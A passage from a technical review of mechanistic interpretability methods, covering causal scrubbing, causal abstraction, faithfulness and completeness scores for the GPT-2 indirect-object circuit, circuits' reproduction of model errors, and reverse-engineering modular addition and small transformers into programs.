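| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The loss from all the claims together is about the sum of the losses from the two more detailed versions, 0.53 and 0.68. Small inaccuracies in the account of each component seem to accumulate, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a much larger network piece by piece. The test of the full hypothesis was also severe, since a single run could combine up to 51 different inputs. A problem at any position is enough to trigger the depth head, so one misleading activation among some 40 positions can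 change its output.

### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

A low score shows that some permitted swap worsened the network's predictions. A high score is harder to interpret because the method averages over many runs, so swaps that improve some predictions can offset swaps that worsen others.

The three-bit network can show this if we change the task. Suppose the correct answer is simply *c*, while the network still computes (*a* XOR *b*) OR *c*. It is wrong in a quarter of cases, when *c* is 0 and the other two bits differ. Resampling *b* changes the output in a quarter of cases, but the network's error rate is still a quarter. The claim that *b* is irrelevant therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though *b* affects the output.

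Scrubbing can even give a network abilities it lacks. In an example from the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, a network has to predict a bit it cannot infer. On easy questions, a correct answer scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. On hard questions, a correct answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it averages 0.25 points per question.

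A researcher wrongly claims that the network has learned the answers to the hard questions. The algorithm then replaces each hard question with any input that has the same answer under the hypothesis, and half of these inputs are easy questions for which the network happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed network behaves as if it had learned half of the hard answers, and it averages about 2.6 points.

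Milder versions of the problem probably occur in real networks. Some language models contain heads that suppress a rule of thumb when it would mislead. If a researcher studies only cases where the rule works, leaving these heads out improves performance, which can hide the absence of another useful component. In the parentheses study, one hypothesis's score rose from 77% to 84% when the team made it more specific, although extra detail normally permits more swaps and lowers the score. The team concluded that the improvement was unjustified and came from breaking up correlations between activations.

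A commenter on the appendix raised a related objection. Suppose a network has learned to output sin(*x*), and a researcher scores it on data where the correct answer is always 0. If the scrubbed network outputs cos(*x*) instead, both networks have an average squared error of 1/2 over a full cycle, so the hypothesis would recover all of the loss while describing a different function. The commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones.

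One of the authors replied that the choice of score determines what the researcher is explaining. A researcher who scores against 0 is explaining why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(*x*) does equally badly. To explain why the network resembles sin(*x*), the researcher should measure its distance from sin(*x*). Comparing outputs can also miss gaps in an explanation. If a network adds two components that each compute sin(*x*) and subtracts a third, a researcher who has found only one of them can still match its output exactly.

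The team preferred average loss because a network's behaviour may be partly noise. In the task where the correct answer is *c*, the bit *b* is noise, and an explanation of how often the network succeeds arguably doesn't need to include it. But reconstruction requires the copy to behave as the original does, including its mistakes. Preserving the average is not enough to meet that standard, and comparing individual outputs, as the commenter wanted, is closer to the right test. Researchers at Redwood later began to look at losses on individual examples as well.

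### Explanations that permit few swaps

Causal scrubbing lowers a hypothesis's score for ignoring information the network uses, but not for being vague. If a researcher claims that every part of a network depends on the entire input, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so the algorithm can't swap anything and the score is 100%. A hypothesis with a single node labelled "decides whether the string is balanced" also scores very well on a network that is almost always right, though it doesn't explain how the network decides.

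The algorithm uses a node's label only to sort inputs into groups, so labels that produce the same groups get the same score. For example, "the bits differ" and "the bits match" are opposites but produce the same groups. The algorithm also has difficulty distinguishing features that usually occur together. The first version of the parentheses hypothesis left out the check for an opening parenthesis and still recovered 88%, because strings that pass the count usually pass that check too.

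Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation is faithful, and that researchers must supply the detail. A detailed explanation lets the test distinguish between algorithms with the same output. For example, a network might compute XOR from two intermediate values, "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1". Suppose a researcher mislabels these components "only *a* is 1" and "only *b* is 1", which is another valid way to compute XOR. When both bits are 0, the incorrect labels permit swaps that make the output wrong in 4 out of 9 cases. If the explanation were a single node labelled "XOR", the test could not tell the two algorithms apart. Even with more detail, the test cannot always single out one explanation, because researchers have proved in general that a network can have several valid ones.

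The available data also limit the test. Two inputs count as equivalent only if the interpretation graph gives them exactly the same value, so the basic method cannot swap activations between inputs whose values are merely close. And if a hypothesis concerns a very rare combination, such as a particular first name at three positions in a text and a surname at three others, the dataset may contain no second example to swap in.

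### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

Causal scrubbing runs one of the many experiments that a hypothesis permits, making as many swaps as it can and drawing them at random. But a correct hypothesis should pass under any permitted set of swaps, so the team proposed an adversarial version. In this version, a second person or a program can add detail to the hypothesis, and the explanation passes only if no addition changes the score by much.

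In the task where the correct answer is *c*, an opponent could add the condition that swapped inputs must agree on *b* whenever *c* is 1. This condition changes nothing, because the output is always 1 when *c* is 1. An opponent who could condition the swaps on whether they help or hurt would separate the improvements from the damage. In the example with easy and hard questions, the opponent could require that hard questions be swapped only with other hard questions. The scrubbed network would then answer "I don't know" to all of them, so it would no longer appear to know the answers.

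To combine two hypotheses, the team allows a swap only if it is allowed under both. This works when the hypotheses use the same graph of the network. But researchers are free to redraw the graph, and it may be impossible to merge two redrawn versions. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. The final version still offers no solution, and the team suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

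### Requiring the explanation to predict changes

All the swaps in causal scrubbing should leave the output unchanged. A good explanation should also predict what happens when an intervention changes the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory around this requirement. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

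Researchers test this with interchange interventions, the same kind of paired swap that InterpBench uses in training. They run the network on a base input, replace the activation of one part with its activation on a source input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these experiments in which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, it measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

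Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both the first pair and the second pair, or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose the base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source input is a square, a pentagon, a triangle and a triangle, so its second pair matches. If we copy the source's result for the second pair into the algorithm's run on the base, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes "true". A network that uses this algorithm should also change its answer when it receives the corresponding activations from the source.

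A small network, written by hand to follow the algorithm, passed the test. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each pair. Another network learned the task by training. Its weights did not reveal its method, and no single group of neurons had to correspond to a step of the algorithm. A technique called distributed alignment search learned a rotation of this network's activations, and the algorithm described the network in the rotated coordinates.

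For the three-bit network, the hypothesis that leaves out *c* has an interchange intervention accuracy of 75%. The network and the algorithm disagree in one case in four, when the source makes the XOR component 0 and the base has *c* = 1. The same error rate gave a loss recovered of 1/3. The two figures differ only because loss recovered corrects for the agreement that shuffled outputs would reach by chance.

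Geiger and colleagues observe that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. Causal scrubbing therefore does not establish that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm, which is an important gap if a rebuilt network is meant to share the original's mechanism. But it is stricter in one way, because it can send different inputs along each route through the network, which a standard interchange intervention cannot do.

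Neither method supplies the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab points out in *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* that researchers may miss a structure if they test the wrong pairing of algorithm and network. Distributed alignment search makes the pairing easier to find, but someone still has to propose the algorithm.

### Use since 2022

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months after its publication that he had been wrong to think he could interpret its scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored near 95%. The scores he had seen could have come from an explanation that missed minor factors or from one too incomplete to be useful.

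In a later review, Shlegeris said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Redwood left the field within months, partly because of these results, and he was glad it did. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, but he saw little follow-up work. He thought this was because the method is awkward to implement, makes explanations look bad, and addresses a question about faithfulness that few researchers were focusing on. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph, because the algorithm follows every route separately.

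Another author replied that researchers had used the method on many very small models, with some success. That author had tested published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic and found they held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. The method also influenced ACDC, the automated search that recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, although ACDC looks for important connections and doesn't require a claim about what any part computes. The interpretability researcher Leo Gao has called for using causal scrubbing as a standard, but its documented successes are mostly on small models.

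## What do faithfulness and completeness scores say about a circuit?

Most researchers who propose a circuit use a simpler test than causal scrubbing. They ablate the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit performs alone. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, tiny by current standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

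They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's final score (logit) for the correct name minus its logit for the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences and preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

### The indirect-object circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the model identifies the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this to 26 attention heads in seven groups:

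| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
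| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. Given a name to copy, each name mover puts it among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads' output comes to signal position. They also left the MLP layers running normally in every test. The model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated, so the circuit's scores depend partly on components that the explanation doesn't cover.

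They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name occurs twice.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Let D be the average logit difference, M the full model, and C the circuit with everything outside it ablated. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

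- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |D(M) − D(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still perform alike after losing the same parts. For every set K of parts of the circuit, |D(M without K) − D(C without K)| is small.
- Minimality: every part matters. For each part v, there is some set K of other parts for which |D(C without K) − D(C without K and v)| is large.

Completeness tests whether a circuit includes the model's redundant parts. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one of them. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer do the task, while the model still can, using the other copy. Redundancy is also why the definition of minimality includes the set K, since removing a part may have no effect until its backup is removed too.

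GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads. The team found them when it ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups compensated.

The circuit scored well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

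Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then searched for bad cases by choosing heads one at a time to widen the gap. The circuit failed this test, the most demanding one, because some sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not explain most of them.

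Choosing by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse circuit. A simpler version without the backup and negative name movers differed from the model by only 0.1. Removing heads at random or in whole groups showed that this version was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Some later work uses "completeness" for a different test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour survives, where the ideal result is 0. Like the original test, this would expose a second copy of a mechanism that the circuit left out, but it takes one experiment instead of millions. Using this kind of test, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found small circuits that reproduced a prediction the model could still largely make without them.

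### Normalised scores

Whether a gap of 0.46 is large depends on the task, so researchers often use a normalised score. It resembles loss recovered, but the baseline is a model with every component ablated, called the empty circuit:

F = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

In the indirect-object task, the circuit scores 3.10 and the full model 3.56 on preference for the correct name. If the empty circuit scores 0, F is 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If the empty circuit scores 1.00, F is (3.10 − 1.00) / (3.56 − 1.00) = 0.82, because F subtracts the preference that remains without the circuit from both scores.

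F can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit work against the correct answer. For example, if a circuit without the negative name movers scored 4.00 and the empty score were 0, F would be 4.00 / 3.56 = 1.12. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads does better alone than the intact model. If the goal is to copy the model, an F of 1.12 is as far off as an F of 0.88.

A circuit can outperform its full model because it works differently. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on prompts in which both names occur twice, and the circuit significantly outperformed the full model. One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the repeated mentions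 of both names in the full model but attends mainly to the subject in the circuit, so the circuit reliably suppresses the wrong answer.

### How the score depends on the method

The figure of 87% comes from one particular way of running the experiment. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test on the same circuit with small changes:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When the ablation also respected the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the original hypothesis best.
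- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating the excluded heads at every token position, instead of treating each position separately, also lowered the score.
- Averaging over more sentences to get the replacement values raised the score.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25 = 89% of the model's average. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit as well.

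Scores also varied widely between prompts. On a few, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which can happen when that difference is close to zero. As in causal scrubbing, the average can therefore be good even when there are large discrepancies in both directions on individual prompts.

A replacement value can also introduce information. One circuit identifies which of three sports an athlete plays, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Mean ablation of the whole model gives about that accuracy, but resample ablation gives 0% because the replacement activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport.

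Often no ablation method is clearly correct, because the right circuit depends on the ablation, as it did for the Tracr models. Zero ablation tests whether the indirect-object circuit includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names, given that a name comes next. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different method, so their scores are not directly comparable.

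### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score such as 0.46 is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as to do worse. They allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
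- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits from Tracr models passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. The indirect-object circuit failed every test, and so did a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. An induction circuit in a small model passed the tests of independence and minimality. The fourth circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the paper gives conflicting results on whether it is minimal.

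The indirect-object circuit outperformed the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Both therefore contain parts of the network that matter for these tasks, though not exactly the right parts.

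In the newer test of completeness, researchers ablate the circuit itself. When they used replacement values from a similar prompt, ablating the indirect-object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. The amount of damage alone therefore can't show how much of a mechanism a circuit contains.

### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardised many of these choices. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement activations, and the final scores come from a private test set.

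The benchmark also separates two goals that researchers had often confused: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding everything that affects its behaviour, including parts that hurt its performance. Mueller and colleagues calculate F for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot F against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. An F of 0.8 at every size would give a CPR of about 0.8 and a CMD of about 0.2. Raising F to 1.2 at every size would improve CPR to about 1.2 but leave CMD at about 0.2.

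CMD is the relevant measure for reconstruction. Random circuits score about 0.7, and the best methods score between 0.01 and 0.03 on the indirect-object task. Results are worse on harder tasks, such as 0.18 for Llama on the more difficult science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further improvements from combining methods and from discarding connections with inconsistent effects. It also reports a CPR of 3.20, so F averaged more than 3 across circuit sizes. These circuits preferred the correct name far more strongly than the model did.

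CMD can be low even when small circuits are unfaithful, because about four fifths of the area comes from circuits with at least 20% of the model's connections. CMD could still round to 0.01 even if every circuit with 0.5% of the connections or fewer had an F of 0.

### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts for the cases where a circuit's output was furthest from the model's, as measured by KL divergence. For the indirect-object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these contexts. The year circuit was more robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely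 answer was the same as the model's.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, focused on the model's mistakes. For example, in a prompt where Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and Courtney gave a bone to someone, GPT-2 small wrongly completes the sentence with "Courtney". If the circuit outputs "Sara", it does the task correctly but fails to explain the model's answer.

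Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. In each group, they measured how often the circuit chose the same name as the model. They tested the hand-found circuit and circuits from three automated methods, with these results under mean ablation:

| Circuit | F | Correct choices kept | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
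| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits keep nearly all of the model's correct choices but miss most of its errors. The automated methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities, whether or not its answers were correct, so a focus on correct answers does not explain the gap. F does not indicate the size of the gap either. Under resample ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors even though its F fell to 0.644.

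The problem is easy to miss because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task. In a separate set of 26,000 prompts, it was wrong on 225. The hand-found circuit matched about 25,605 of the model's 25,775 correct choices and 32 of its errors, for an overall agreement of 98.6%. Reproducing every error would have raised that only to 99.3%. A one-line program that always outputs the name that occurs once would reproduce none of the errors but still agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, more than the circuit did.

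The hand-found circuit reproduces a much smaller share of the model's errors than of its correct answers, and how weakly the model preferred its answer explains little of this gap. Errors might be harder to reproduce because the model is nearly undecided when it makes them, so a small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching each error with a correct answer for which the model's preference was about equally strong. The circuit kept 94.9% of the matched correct answers and reproduced 14.8% of the errors.

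### Finding the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that would restore the errors. They selected 63 of 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular token position. On the 26,000 prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors, or 75.1%, up from 14.2%. It also lost 106 correct choices, so agreement on the prompts the model answers correctly fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, even though the circuit now reproduced five times as many errors.

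Adding 63 randomly chosen heads in similar positions reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the subject reproduced 20.4%, with the same effect on correct choices as the real extension. The extension also helped under resample ablation, raising error reproduction from 40.9% to 60.9%. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, however, it reduced agreement on correct choices by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had meant to allow.

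Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information about a snack, the extended circuit gave the correct name on 107 of these prompts. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. With the added heads in place, the S-inhibition heads' output made the name movers attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. Inserting only this changed output into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The dependence on the object fits the earlier finding about romantic objects, although the researchers don't know which properties of an object matter.

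In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name. The name movers then copy that name less, and the negative name movers suppress it more. This change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

The original explanation was therefore wrong to leave these influences out, but including them makes the circuit larger and harder to understand. An automated search added 63 heads at particular positions to the original 26 because they improved the match. Zhang and colleagues traced some of the main effects but did not explain what each addition computes.

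### Where the gap is smaller

Some circuits reproduce a model's errors about as well as its correct answers. In the task of predicting argument names in Python documentation, the model is wrong about 35% of the time. A circuit found by edge attribution patching reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation, and 66.3% of both under resample ablation. The gap between the two rates can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. For the hand-found circuit in the same task, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

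Results on the benchmark's science questions were mixed. One of Llama's circuits, with 2% of the connections, kept 80.0% of correct answers and reproduced 54.9% of errors. But it kept only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close to a tie as the errors, so the gap may have arisen because errors tended to be closer to a tie. For Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained on the easier questions even when the correct answers and errors were similarly close to a tie.

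Including more errors in the data used to find a circuit, or giving them more weight, does not reliably solve the problem. On the harder science questions, Gemma was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find its circuits. The circuit with 1% of the connections kept 80.3% of correct answers but reproduced 54.4% of errors, although Gemma's CMD on this task was a low 0.05. In the indirect-object task, the researchers gave errors half of the total weight when ACDC searched for a circuit. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

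Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors a necessary test of an explanation, but not a sufficient one. In one experiment, the circuit reproduced the model's errors better when they took the replacement activations from prompts that the model got wrong. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the subject worked at least as well, even though it does not help explain how the model makes its mistakes.

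## Can a trained network be turned back into a short program?

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but rebuilding the network also requires knowing what each part computes. Researchers have worked this out almost completely for one small, single-layer transformer that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it memorised those first. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

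### Addition on a circle

The trained network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding table turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

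   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For every possible answer *c*, the output tables compute

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

When *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine in step 3 is 1.

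The method is easier to follow with remainders after division by 7. Take 5 + 4, which gives 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. Five sevenths and four sevenths make nine sevenths, which points in the same direction as two sevenths. The scores at frequencies 1 and 2 are:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
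| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38, and adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more in the real network because it has 113 possible answers. At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, nearly matching the right one, but which wrong answers come close depends on the frequency. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

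### Putting the formulas into the network

To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the values their formulas predict. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. In a stricter test, the team kept only the terms for cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%.

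They also replaced the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3. This is close to a full reconstruction, since it requires only five frequencies and five fitted weights. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using it in their place lowered the loss by about 80%. When they instead removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than guessing evenly among all 113 answers.

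The lower loss means the formula adds better than the network does. The remaining 5% of the variation is something the network does that the explanation omits, and it apparently makes the network's answers slightly less certain. The formula's better performance still counts as a mismatch with the network, as it does when a circuit outperforms its model.

The explanation also has a gap in step 2. The formulas there multiply numbers, but the MLP's non-linear function only replaces negative numbers with 0. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed which values come out of the MLP but not how it computes them.

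### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn a different method for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 58. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so its heads could not help with the multiplication. It learned a method they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The scores for a possible answer *c* are:

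Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the same for every *c*, so at a single frequency both methods normally rank the possible answers in the same order, but the sizes of their scores differ. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

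The Pizza method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and some that did not use circles at all. Small changes in architecture could switch a network from one method to another.

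Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza network's MLP by running it on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that this description is no shorter than the calculation itself and would be impractical for larger inputs. The paper instead explains the MLP as doing numerical integration, in which a sum of many sampled values approximates an integral.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas share one algorithm at a more abstract level. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and together the groups single out one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm could build a network that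 adds correctly, but would not know whether to build a Clock or a Pizza.

### From recurrent networks to Python

This took a lot of manual work for one sum. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and simplifies its weights without reducing its accuracy. It then groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which reduces the network to lookup tables. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces each table, and writes the result as a Python program.

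In the network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS produced a program that uses the addition method children learn at school. At each position, the program adds the two digits and the carry, and carries a 1 if the total is more than 1. Michaud and colleagues proved that this program is correct for binary numbers of any length.

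The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. The simplification made the programs much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has seen, MIPS without the simplification produced a program full of constants such as 190 and 480. With the simplification, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries into a lookup table, so no short formula fit the table. Others came from networks that did not work in discrete steps. For example, MIPS failed on tasks that involve finding the most common digit so far, because the networks tracked it with a continuous quantity.

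### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Finding the most common symbol is one of the easiest tasks for RASP, since its aggregate operation computes averages. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs used networks compiled by Tracr. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers whose design was modified so that they could be converted into programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled small transformers that had the standard GPT-2 design and were trained in the ordinary way.

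They first rewrite the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. It differs from RASP mainly in letting a head weight the positions it reads from unequally, as real attention heads do.

The residual stream starts as the sum of a token part and a position part, so when a head in the first layer compares two positions, the comparison splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The program has a separate select line for each, with its own table of scores. A table that compares tokens has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read it, whereas the dimensions of the residual stream usually have no clear meaning.

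This rewriting depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply before each attention and MLP step. Leaving out a constant term, it computes

(*x* − mean of *x*) / (spread of *x*) · *g*

where *g* is a set of learned weights. Dividing by the spread, which changes from input to input, mixes the parts of the sum together. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace the division with fixed weights:

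(*x* − mean of *x*) · *g*′

If this changes nothing, the program provably gives the same output as the network on every input.

The program can be enormous, because it needs a separate variable for every route through the network. For a model with four layers of four heads, the program starts with two variables, the token and the position. In each layer, the heads add four new versions of every variable, and the MLP then adds another version of each variable, old and new. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 2,000 by the start of the last layer. Each head needs a select line for every pair of variables, so select lines in the last layer alone make up about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

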